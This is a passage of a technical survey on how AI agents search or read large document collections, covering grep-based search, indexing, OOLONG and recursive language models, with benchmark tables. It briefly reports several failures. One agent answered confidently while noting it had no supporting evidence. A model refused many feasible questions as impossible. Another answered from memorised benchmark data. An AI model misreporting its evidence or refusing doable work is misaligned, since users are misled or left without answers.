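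To build the corpus, Chen and colleagues gave the model o3 each question and its answer and had it look for web pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking these pages and looking for missing ones, and 830 questions passed. To make the search difficult, the researchers also had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries and added the pages that Google returned for them to the corpus. The documents average about 5,200 words and total roughly 520 million.

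The average question has 6.1 evidence documents. About 2.9 of these also contain the answer, and Chen and colleagues call them gold documents. In the standard set-up, each search gives the agent the first 512 tokens of five documents (k = 5).

The table shows recall of the evidence set, in percent. The single searches used the whole question as the query, while GPT-5 wrote its own queries.

| Search tool | One search, k = 5 | One search, k = 100 | GPT-5, repeated searches |
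|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.2 | 4.7 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 14.5 | 47.7 | 79.0 |

GPT-5 averaged 22 to 23 searches per question, so it saw at most about 115 documents. That is little more than the 100 documents in the middle column, so most of its advantage must have come from better queries. This is clearest with BM25, which found almost nothing from the original questions because they tend to describe people and events without naming them. It worked fairly well once GPT-5 had names to search for. The search tool still mattered, since GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with BM25 and 70.1% with Qwen3 embeddings.

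GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly when it received all the evidence documents, but only 35.4% when it had to search with Qwen3 embeddings. For the smaller Qwen3-32B, the figures were 83.3% and 10.4%. Qwen3-32B averaged less than one search per question, even though it was instructed to use the search tool. These models are old by now, but their results show that a model can be bad at finding evidence even if it answers well when given that evidence.

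### Searching with text commands

All of these agents still received a short ranked list from each search. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the ranking. Their agents search the files with ordinary command-line programs, an approach called direct corpus interaction (DCI). They mainly use grep, or the faster rg, to print every line that contains a given word or pattern. An agent can chain commands, for example to find all lines with "director" and keep only those that also contain "brother". It can also list folders, count matches, and open a file at a particular line. The method needs no embeddings or index.

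One of the questions asks which club a player on the losing side of a football match belonged to. It gives twelve clues about the match but doesn't name a team, a player or a tournament. According to the clues, the match ended 1–0, with one yellow card, two substitutions by each team and fewer than 35,000 spectators, and the scorer later credited "technique" rather than power. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 80 turns to answer the question, and Li and colleagues reproduce the main steps.

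1. The agent reasoned that a limit of two substitutions pointed to a match between 1970 and 1993, and guessed that it was a World Cup match.
2. It listed the files from ESPN's British website and noticed a report titled England 1–0 Belgium, dated 26 June 1990. The report gave an attendance of 34,520 and David Platt as the scorer.
3. It opened a *Guardian* article in which Platt said of the goal, "It was all technique." In the same article, his teammate Chris Waddle recalled seeing the Belgian player Enzo Scifo at Auxerre.
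4. It checked the dates of birth of two Belgian players. Scifo was born 20 days before Stéphane Demol, in the same year as Platt, which matched the last clues. The answer was AJ Auxerre.

Most of the clues were useless as search terms but worked well for checking a candidate answer. The file names also helped the agent. The corpus was stored in folders named after websites, with each file named after its page, so the agent could list a folder to see which of that site's pages the corpus contained.

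Sonnet 4.6 answered 69.0% of all 830 questions correctly with Qwen3 embeddings and 80.0% with DCI. The total cost was 29% lower with DCI, at $1,016 instead of $1,440. But the DCI agent ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's program for coding agents, while the other used the benchmark's own software, so these differences may not be due to the search method alone.

An agent's accuracy can depend heavily on the program that runs it. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared grep with embedding search on 116 questions about long chat histories. Claude Opus 4.6 with grep scored 93.1% in an agent program called Chronos and 76.7% in Claude Code. Grep beat embedding search in all ten combinations of model and program when the results appeared directly in the conversation. When the results went into a file that the agent had to open, embedding search won in five of the ten.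 This change alone lowered GPT-5.4's score with grep from 93.1% to 55.2%.

Sen and colleagues limit their claim to these comparisons and do not conclude that grep is better in general. Embeddings may have contributed even to the grep results, because Chronos started each question by giving the model the top 15 results of an embedding search.

A smaller test by Li and colleagues makes it less likely that Claude Code explains the whole gain on BrowseComp-Plus. They ran GPT-5.4 nano in a much simpler program with only grep and a file reader. It answered 61% of 100 sampled questions correctly, while the same model with Qwen3 embeddings answered 45%. The two setups used about the same number of tool calls (19 with grep and 18 with embeddings). When the model could also use the other commands, its score rose to 73%, but the number of calls nearly doubled.

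### Finding a document and using it

With Sonnet 4.6, DCI correctly answered 176 questions that the embedding agent got wrong, and the reverse happened on 76. Li and colleagues found that the embedding agent had come across none of the gold documents for 34 of the 176 questions, some for 83 and all for 59. Finding more gold documents could not have helped on those 59, about a third of the 176.

This suggests that the embedding agent often failed to use what it had found. But a document counted as found if any part of it appeared in the results, and the standard search tool shows only the first 512 tokens. For 13.5% of the questions, no gold document has the answer in its first 512 tokens. The agent may have had the right document in its results without seeing the passage with the answer. Chen and colleagues had already found that letting GPT-4.1 open whole documents raised its accuracy from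 35.4% to 43.6%.

Li and colleagues attribute the 83 partial cases to missing links in the chain of evidence. That is plausible even though each gold document contains the answer. For example, the *Guardian* article mentions Auxerre, but an agent that hasn't yet identified the match has no reason to pick out that name.

The results for GPT-5.4 nano look stranger at first. In the sample of 100 questions, it found 28% of the gold documents with DCI and 57% with embeddings, yet it answered 73% of the questions correctly with DCI and only 45% with embeddings. One gold document can be enough, however, and the two versions found at least one for similar shares of the questions (70% and 74%). They differed more in how closely they looked at the documents. Li and colleagues measured this by dividing each document into segments of equal length. If a document has b segments and the agent sees a passage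 of a segments, the score is

1 − log a / log b

For a document of 64 segments, a passage of eight segments scores 0.5 and a single segment scores 1. The average was 0.48 with DCI and 0.22 with embeddings. Part of this difference comes from how much text each tool prints, since grep prints single lines and the embedding tool prints 512 tokens. The score doesn't measure whether the passage contained the answer. The sample was probably easier than the full test, because the small DCI agent scored only 62.9% on all 830 questions.

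Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AtlasNav*, separate finding from reading more precisely by checking, for each question, whether a needed document appeared in the results, whether the agent opened it, and whether the decisive passage entered the model's context. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash and DCI, 13.4% of the questions were missing some evidence at the first stage, 15.4% at the second and 18.8% at the third, so most of the loss came from documents that never appeared in the results. Finding the document seems to become the main problem again once an agent can read closely.

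When all the decisive passages had entered the context, accuracy was above 90%. With Dr-DCI, a later variant of DCI, DeepSeek had all the decisive passages in its context for 75.5% of the questions but answered 84.6% correctly. It therefore answered at least 9% of the questions correctly without all the listed evidence, either because it had learned the fact in training or because it found an equivalent passage that wasn't on the list.

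### Scanning and indexing

DCI became much less reliable as the corpus grew. Li and colleagues added unrelated web pages and tested the Sonnet 4.6 agent on 100 questions. With 200,000 documents, the average number of tool calls rose from 38.5 to 86.9, and accuracy fell by 13.6 points. With 400,000 documents, the agent averaged 122.4 calls, and its accuracy was 37.5%. On 20 questions, it reached the limit on tool calls.

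Mainen (2026), in *The Library Theorem*, gives a simple account of the underlying cost. Suppose that one of N pages contains a fact and nothing indicates which. A reader who goes through them one by one has to read (N + 1)/2 pages on average, because the fact is equally likely to be on any page. With an index whose pages each divide the remaining material into b parts, the reader needs at most

⌈log_b N⌉ + 1

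page reads, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a million pages and b = 100, that is four reads instead of about 500,000. If an agent also adds a page of notes at every step and scans them all each time, the total cost over T steps grows with T². With an index, it grows only with T log T.

Mainen had GPT-4o-mini look up random codes on pages of ten items each, with and without an index. With 50 pages, the model read a median of 21 pages without the index and one with it. Sorting the pages did not help at this size, because the model lost track of its place when it tried to repeatedly halve the search range. The newer GPT-5.4 searched the sorted pages almost perfectly but still needed about five times as many reads as with an index.

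The theorem doesn't apply directly to DCI, because grep does the scanning and the model reads only the matches. But the number of matches also tends to grow with the corpus. If a word appears in 50 of 100,000 documents, it will appear in about 200 of 400,000 similar ones, and the agent has to work out which of them matter. It often sees only the first few. More than half of the small DCI agent's shell commands passed the matches to head, a program that keeps only the first lines. This limits the results as a top-k cutoff does, but the lines are not ranked by relevance.

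A larger corpus therefore reduces accuracy less when the search terms are distinctive. Guo and colleagues also tested DCI on PhantomWiki, a generated encyclopedia of short articles about linked entities. Accuracy fell only from 70.0% to 58.5% when the corpus grew from about 10,000 files to a million, perhaps because an exact name still matched few articles.

Corpus growth affects an embedding index less, at least in the first search. When Chen and colleagues increased the corpus from 100,195 to 9.8 million documents, recall in the top five fell from 14.5% to 11.6%. However, someone has to decide how to organise an index before any question arrives, which Tang and colleagues call a bet. Mainen's readers already had the exact code to look up, but a BrowseComp-Plus question rarely contains such a key. A wrong index can also be worse than none. When Mainen shuffled the index entries for the 50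 pages, accuracy was 58%, compared with 94% without an index.

### Combining the two

An index can also make an exact search faster without changing its results. In *GrepSeek*, Salemi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a compact model to search 21 million Wikipedia passages with shell commands. Each search initially took 5.39 seconds on average. They then built an index that lists the documents containing each word and can find words that contain a given string, since a search for "16" must also match "2016". The system uses the index to rule out documents that cannot match, then runs the original command on the rest. This cut the average to 0.07 seconds, after 21 minutes of preparation. Splitting the corpus into 32 parts and searching them in parallel took 0.71 seconds and needed almost no preparation.

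Training the model was harder than speeding up the search. Reinforcement learning alone produced commands that returned far too much text, so Salemi and colleagues first gave the model examples of good searches. To make these examples, they gave a second model the answer, and it worked backwards to the supporting documents without using the answer as a search term. A third model, which didn't have the answer, helped turn these steps into a search that ran forwards. The finished system did best on five of eight question sets, including BrowseComp-Plus, and scored 5.7% better on average than the strongest alternative. The faster search still returns the same lines, so it doesn't help an agent that has too many matches to sort through.

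Dr-DCI and AtlasNav, the system that Guo and colleagues built, try to direct the agent to a promising part of the corpus. Dr-DCI gathers a smaller workspace of documents for each question. AtlasNav organises the whole corpus in advance by linking documents in four ways: by topic, by the people or things they refer to, by events, and by relations such as causes. It then groups the linked documents into regions. When a question arrives, AtlasNav ranks the documents in each of these four ways and with BM25, and combines the five rankings with the score

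s(d) = Σ w_c / (κ + rank_c(d)), summed over the rankings c

Here d is a document, rank_c(d) is its position in ranking c, and κ is a constant that limits the influence of the top positions. A trained model sets the weights w_c for each question. The highest-scoring documents determine which regions the agent sees first, but the agent can still open any document in the corpus.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on BrowseComp-Plus. In the last column, the model received the gold documents and did not have to search.

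| Model | DCI | Dr-DCI | AtlasNav | Gold documents supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 87.35 | 87.83 | 91.81 | 96.51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81.45 | 84.58 | 92.05 | 96.51 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 62.89 | 71.08 | 79.04 | 96.14 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 36.99 | 50.96 | 72.53 | 95.42 |

AtlasNav's 92.05% appears to be the best score on the full corpus as of late 2026. The recursive language models covered in a later section were scored on an easier version with 1,000 documents per question. The four models were almost equally good at answering from the right documents, so the large differences between them came mainly from the search. AtlasNav helped most with models that searched badly on their own. It also cost 30% less per question than Dr-DCI with DeepSeek, excluding the cost of organising the corpus.

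### Stopping with evidence missing

Repeated search can fix a retrieval failure when each result can suggest a better query. The agent can find the missing name in a multi-hop question, replace a search term that the documents don't use, or drop a wrong candidate. The gains shrink as the search goes on. With AtlasNav, DeepSeek had answered 41.6% of the questions correctly after 15 turns, 80.8% after 60, 90.4% after 120 and 92.1% after 300. GPT-5.6 Luna with DCI gained nothing between 120 and 300 turns.

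BrowseComp-Plus suits this method because each question has a single answer and many clues to check it against. An agent that has found England's match against Belgium can confirm the attendance, the scorer and the substitutions, and then stop. An agent that must find every match of some kind has no similar way to tell when its search is complete. On EnterpriseRAG-Bench, the test on generated company documents, AtlasNav scored 95.2 out of 100 on basic questions but 67.0 on those that required complete evidence.

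Suppose an agent searches the company corpus for sponsors of rowing clubs, using the terms "rowing", "regatta" and "boathouse", and finds two. The searches miss a third sponsor because its record describes the sponsorship only as "pays for the town's eights and sculls". As in the count of Portuguese companies, the agent would get the same results if that record did not exist, so it cannot tell whether there is a third sponsor.

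Even an empty result can be misleading. In another example from Li and colleagues, a small agent was looking for a novel in which the main character finds a tank of sea creatures. Its search for "tank" displayed nothing, probably because the output exceeded a size limit. Soon afterwards, it found a mention of "The Lobster Tank" and identified the book.

The agent sometimes answers even when it has signs that evidence is missing. One question concerned a footballer on loan to an English club in 2019 whom an opponent had squirted with a water bottle. The agent found no document about the incident but settled on Denis Suárez, whom Barcelona had lent to Arsenal. It then had to identify a European match in which he had been on Barcelona's bench. Near the end, it noted that it had found no evidence of either the incident or the match. Its final answer still began "Based on all available corpus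 evidence" and named Inter Milan. The expected answer was FC Krasnodar. Barcelona's group opponents that season were PSV Eindhoven, Tottenham and Inter, so the agent had probably also chosen the wrong player.

Agents can learn to signal this kind of doubt. Chen and colleagues asked each model how confident it was and compared its confidence with its accuracy. With Qwen3 embeddings, the calibration error, or the gap between the two, was 9% for GPT-5 and 55% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 was right only 35% of the time, so most of its error must have come from overconfidence. A well-calibrated agent can report that it is probably wrong when the clues don't fit. But if it has correctly found two rowing-club sponsors, its results won't show that it has missed a third. It would have to check every record to rule that out.

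## Reading everything: OOLONG and recursive language models

A language model that reads all 1,000 company records doesn't depend on a search that could miss the third rowing-club sponsor. But it still has to recognise every sponsor and count them correctly. OOLONG, a test published in November 2025, measures how well models do this kind of work when the text fits in their context windows. Recursive language models, which followed a month later, spread the reading over many model calls.

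### How scores fall with length

*OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) builds most of its test from ten collections of short texts that already had category labels. One collection consists of questions labelled by the kind of answer they ask for, such as a person, a place or a number. Each prompt contains many texts, each with a date and a user number but without its label. The model then has to say, for example, which category is most common, or whether a category became more common after a certain date. To answer, it has to classify nearly all the entries and combine the results. A prompt of 131,000 tokens holds about 3,200 entries from the collection of questions.

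The individual entries are easy to classify. Bertsch and colleagues had two modest models try each one and removed those that both got wrong, which was less than 1% of every collection. If the right answer is a number y and the model gives ŷ, it earns

0.75^|y − ŷ|

so a count that is off by one earns 0.75 and a count that is off by ten earns 0.06. Other answers must match exactly. The table shows average scores out of 100 by the length of the text in tokens.

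| Model | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 70.6 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 84.5 | 76.1 | 61.2 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 62.8 | 55.7 | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 54.0 | 47.3 | 35.3 | 23.1 |

The models mostly had trouble picking out the relevant entries and adding them up. Even the longest of these texts takes up less than half of GPT-5's context window, so the falling scores are not due to missing text. Misclassified entries explain little of the decline either. When Bertsch and colleagues added the right label to every entry, the scores of four models rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gain was not consistently larger for longer texts.

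The models lost some points on questions they never answered. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions and got 44.5% of those right. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32%, often describing the task as impossible, but got 52.8% of those right, so a newer model can score lower without being worse at counting. Gemini 3 Pro used its whole output allowance on reasoning for 45% of the questions and returned nothing.

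The test is still hard for more recent models. In *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 64% of 50 OOLONG questions with texts of 128,000 tokens. *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored below 20 on the longest texts, which run to a million tokens. The strongest models of late 2026 may well do better.

GPT-5 did worse when it searched the text than when it read all of it. The test used a second part of OOLONG, which has transcripts of a Dungeons & Dragons show and questions such as how many times the players rolled dice in an episode. Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 a keyword search tool and a way to run code, and let it take up to five steps. With one episode, it scored 16 points lower than when it read the whole transcript, and with two episodes it scored 18 points lower.

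### Why finding one fact is easier

Many tests of long context windows plant a fact in unrelated text and ask the model to find it. Success on these tests predicts little about performance on OOLONG. In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, Sandlund (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on OOLONG and on RULER, a set of 13 tasks, eight of which involve planted facts. The RULER score was 95.4% at both 10,000 and 320,000 tokens, while the OOLONG score fell from 71.8% to 47.9%. Sandlund used only 30 OOLONG questions per length, so the individual scores are rough, but the difference between the two tests is large.

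A question about a planted fact is constant, because the model needs to recognise only one sentence however long the text is. To answer a linear question, such as how many companies are in Portugal, the model has to make a decision about every record and keep a running total. Doubling the records doubles the number of decisions that can go wrong.

Length alone is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 did well on several baseline tasks but much worse as the tasks became harder, even though the synthetic texts stayed at 128,000 tokens.

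### How a recursive language model works

*Recursive Language Models*, by Zhang and colleagues, introduced the recursive language model in December 2025. The method needs no special training. An ordinary model works inside a program that lets it write and run code, and that code can call other models. The procedure has four steps.

1. The program stores the whole text as a variable in a Python session. The main model receives the question, the length of the text and a short sample of it.
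2. The main model writes code. The code can print part of the text, search it, or divide it into pieces and send each piece to another model with an instruction.
3. The program runs the code and keeps the full results in variables. It shows the main model only a short extract of whatever the code prints, so the results do not fill the model's context window.
4. The main model writes more code if necessary. When it is finished, it either writes out an answer or names the variable that contains it.

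In the company corpus, the 600,000 tokens of text would not fit in GPT-5's context window. The main model could instead look at two records to learn their format, then write this code to count the companies in Portugal:

```python
countries = {}
for i in range(0, 1000, 20):
    countries.update(ask_model(records[i:i+20],
        "In which country is each company's head office?"))
answer = list(countries.values()).count("Portugal")
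```

`ask_model` sends 20 records to a model and returns a country for each. The loop calls it 50 times, with about 12,000 tokens of text each time. At that length, GPT-5 scored about 85 on OOLONG even when it had to do the counting itself. In this code, the model only names countries, and Python counts them.

The same loop works for other questions. To find which companies sponsor a rowing club, a model reads each company's record and can recognise that one that "pays for the town's eights and sculls" is a sponsor. Nobody has to add a sponsorship column to a table in advance. To find the two companies that share a director, the calls can list every company's directors, and the code can look for a name that appears twice.

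Reading every record does not guarantee an exact count. Suppose the called models misjudge 1% of the Portuguese companies and 1% of the others. On average, they will miss 1.4 of the 140 Portuguese companies and wrongly include 8.6 of the other 860, so the count will average about 147. To have a 90% chance of judging all 1,000 records correctly, the models would need an error rate of about one in 10,000.

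The main model may also leave some records unread. If its code first discards every record without the word "rowing", the model will miss the third sponsor, just as a search agent would.

### Results with GPT-5

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the main model and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the recursive calls. They tested this setup on 50 OOLONG questions about texts of 131,000 tokens and on OOLONG-Pairs, 20 questions they wrote themselves. OOLONG-Pairs uses texts of only 32,000 tokens but requires a model to combine information about pairs of entries. They also tested it on 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, giving it 1,000 documents per question, always including the ones needed for the answer.

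At depth 0, the main model can write code but cannot call other models. At depth 1, it can call ordinary models. At greater depths, the models it calls can write code and make calls of their own. OpenCode is a coding agent that searches and reads the text in a file.

| Method | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs | BrowseComp-Plus, 1,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 44.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 (text too long) |
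| GPT-5 with code and keyword search | 38.0 | 24.7 | 51.0 |
| OpenCode | 52.0 | 4.8 | 94.0 |
| Recursive model, depth 0 | 36.0 | 43.9 | 88.0 |
| Recursive model, depth 1 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 91.3 |
| Recursive model, depth 2 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 92.0 |
| Recursive model, depth 3 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 92.0 |

The gain on OOLONG is fairly weak evidence, because each question is worth two points. At depth 1, the recursive model leads GPT-5 alone by the equivalent of about six questions and OpenCode by about two. The depth 0 results help explain the gain. Without other models to classify the entries, the code could only approximate their categories from keywords, and the score was lower than for GPT-5 alone.

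The difference on OOLONG-Pairs is much too large to be due to chance, even with only 20 questions. Part of the recursive language model's advantage probably comes from how it produces the answers, which can be very long lists. It can use code to build the list in a variable, while GPT-5 alone has to write every item itself.

On BrowseComp-Plus, OpenCode beat the best recursive model by two points, or three questions. Recursion should matter least on this kind of task, because each question needs only a few documents and a good search can find them. The recursive model apparently searched too, since its runs at depth 1 cost an average of $0.99, while having GPT-5-mini read all 6 to 11 million tokens would have cost $1.50 to $2.75.

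On OOLONG, the average cost was $0.43 at depth 1, compared with $0.14 for GPT-5 alone. Most recursive runs were cheap, but a few in which the model had difficulty finding an answer were very expensive. The method also depends on how well the main model writes code. With Qwen3-Coder, the OOLONG score fell from 48.0 at depth 1 to 26.0 at depth 2. Zhang and colleagues attribute such drops to syntax errors, which deeper recursion spreads to the called models.

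### A replication with other models

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2 on 20 questions per test. Both models found every planted fact when they read the text directly. With recursion at depth 1, they found 85% and 90%. At depth 2, DeepSeek found 70% and averaged 344.5 seconds per question, compared with 3.6 seconds without recursion. When asked for the "magic numbers" planted in one text, DeepSeek gave the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead. Token use also rose by orders of magnitude.

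On OOLONG, recursion at depth 1 raised DeepSeek's score from 0% to 42.1% but lowered Kimi K2's from 86.6% to 60.0%. The 0% is misleading because DeepSeek had found answers without recursion but had written long explanations instead of using the required format. The texts Kimi K2 was given were at most about 65,000 tokens long, so it had less to gain from dividing them, and in some recursive runs it returned a line of code instead of the answer. Wang ran each test only once, but the results are a good reason not to use recursion for every question.

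### Coding agents and trained readers

Later coding agents did better on OOLONG than the original recursive method. Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors*, gave agents long texts as files. On 199 questions with texts of 1,000 to 4 million tokens, GPT-5 scored 59.2% with the text in its prompt, 64.4% as a recursive model and 71.8% in the coding agent Codex. Lumer, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, then combined the two ideas, so that each call started a full agent with its own files and tools. This raised GPT-5's score to 81.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 89.8%. They did not measure the cost.

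Some scores on this public test may reflect memorised data. Ehrlich and Blackman found that Opus 4.6 sometimes identified the source of the entries. In one case, it wrote that all 3,182 questions in the text matched a labelled dataset, and gave the exact count from that dataset. After they removed such cases, Opus 4.6 averaged 70.3 with Claude Code and 74.8 with Volt, their own coding agent.

Pham and colleagues compared cost as well as accuracy. They used GPT-5.6 Sol on OOLONG and on tests of their own, two of which require comparisons between documents. In one, the model must find the 15 memos out of 700 that conflict with the others. For example, one memo says that Ms. Lee teaches Algebra 101, another gives her a Monday class, and a third puts the Algebra 101 teacher on Friday. In the other, it must find all five pairs of programs, among 200, that do the same thing. The table shows the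 percentage of correct answers, with the cost per question in brackets.

| Method | OOLONG | Conflicting memos | Matching programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading directly | 64 ($0.69) | 44 ($1.17) | 44 ($0.78) |
| Recursive model | 78 ($3.70) | 92 ($7.23) | 2 ($7.86) |
| mini-swe-agent, a simple coding agent | 86 ($0.22) | 100 ($0.58) | 42 ($1.34) |
| Embedding search agent | 70 ($0.75) | 6 ($2.77) | 52 ($2.68) |

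The memo results show that similarity search can do badly when facts matter only in combination. A search returned related memos but often missed some of those involved in a conflict. The coding agent copied the facts into a table once and had a script check the combinations, which was also far cheaper than calling a model repeatedly.

Embedding search did best on the programs, because two programs that do the same thing tend to have similar vectors. It gave the model a short list of candidates to compare closely. The recursive model spent many of its calls sorting the programs by purpose and was left with too many near matches. Searching can therefore work better than reading everything, even for questions about pairs.

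Training can teach smaller models to divide the work. Sandlund trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, to read part of a text and pass the rest to copies of itself, each limited to 8,000 tokens of context. On OOLONG texts of 320,000 tokens, it scored 47.0%, almost the same as GPT-5.4 with the whole text in its context window. Neither score is high, and in the trained system, the copies' mistakes in classifying entries and merging results accumulated as the texts grew longer.

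Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained a model on OOLONG texts of 32,000 tokens and tested it on texts eight times as long. When the model worked recursively, its score on the long texts closely followed its score on the short ones. When it read the texts directly, it improved less on the long ones. This makes sense because a longer text takes more passes through the loop, but each call still receives a piece about the same size as in training.

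### How the number of calls grows

A linear question, such as how many companies are in Portugal, needs n/r calls if each call reads r of the n records. At 20 records per call, that is 50 calls for 1,000 records and 50,000 calls for a million.

A quadratic question needs many more calls if a model has to compare every pair directly. Suppose a user asks which company's waste could serve as another's raw material. With one pair per call, 1,000 records require 499,500 calls. Groups are more efficient. The system can divide the records into groups of 10 and give each call two groups, so that every pair of records appears together in at least one call. With G groups, this takes

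G(G − 1)/2

calls. For 1,000 records, G is 100 and the system makes 4,950 calls. For a million records, G is 100,000 and it makes about 5 billion.

The table also gives the cost of reading the records at $0.25 per million tokens, the GPT-5-mini price implied by Zhang and colleagues' estimate. This cost excludes instructions and answers.

| Type of question | Calls, 1,000 records | Cost | Calls, 1,000,000 records | Cost |
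|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 20 records per call | 50 | $0.15 | 50,000 | $150 |
| Quadratic, two groups of 10 per call | 4,950 | $15 | 5 billion | $15 million |

A linear question is therefore affordable even for a million records, as long as people don't ask new ones constantly. The system can run the calls in parallel to answer quickly. Comparing every pair of a million records is too expensive for most purposes, and if the price fell tenfold, the same budget would cover only about three times as many records.

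Larger groups would reduce the number of calls, but each call would have more to compare and, judging by the OOLONG scores, accuracy would probably fall. It is often better to compare short lists instead of whole records. The system could first have models extract each company's waste products and raw materials, which takes 50 calls for 1,000 records, and then compare those lists. This takes little more computation than a linear question, but the system will miss any match that depends on a detail left out of the lists.

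### Training a model on the corpus

Training on the corpus also exposes a model to all the text, and it avoids rereading the text for every question. *Continually self-improving AI*, the source of the reranking result in the first section, compares this approach with retrieval. Both approaches used Llama 3 8B and the same multiple-choice questions about 265 documents totaling 1.3 million tokens.

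Training on the documents themselves did not help, so a stronger language model wrote 455 million tokens of new text about the people, places and ideas in the documents and how these relate to each other. Training on this text raised accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2% without retrieval. Retrieval alone raised the original model's accuracy to 60.4%, and combining the two gave 62.6%.

Training achieved about 80% of the gain from retrieval, but it required 350 times as much text as the corpus contained. The test also suited retrieval, because each search query named the right document. It does not show whether a trained model could count the companies in Portugal, which would require recalling all 140 without a list to check against. If one of those companies moved to Spain, a retrieval system would need only an updated record, while the trained model would need more training.
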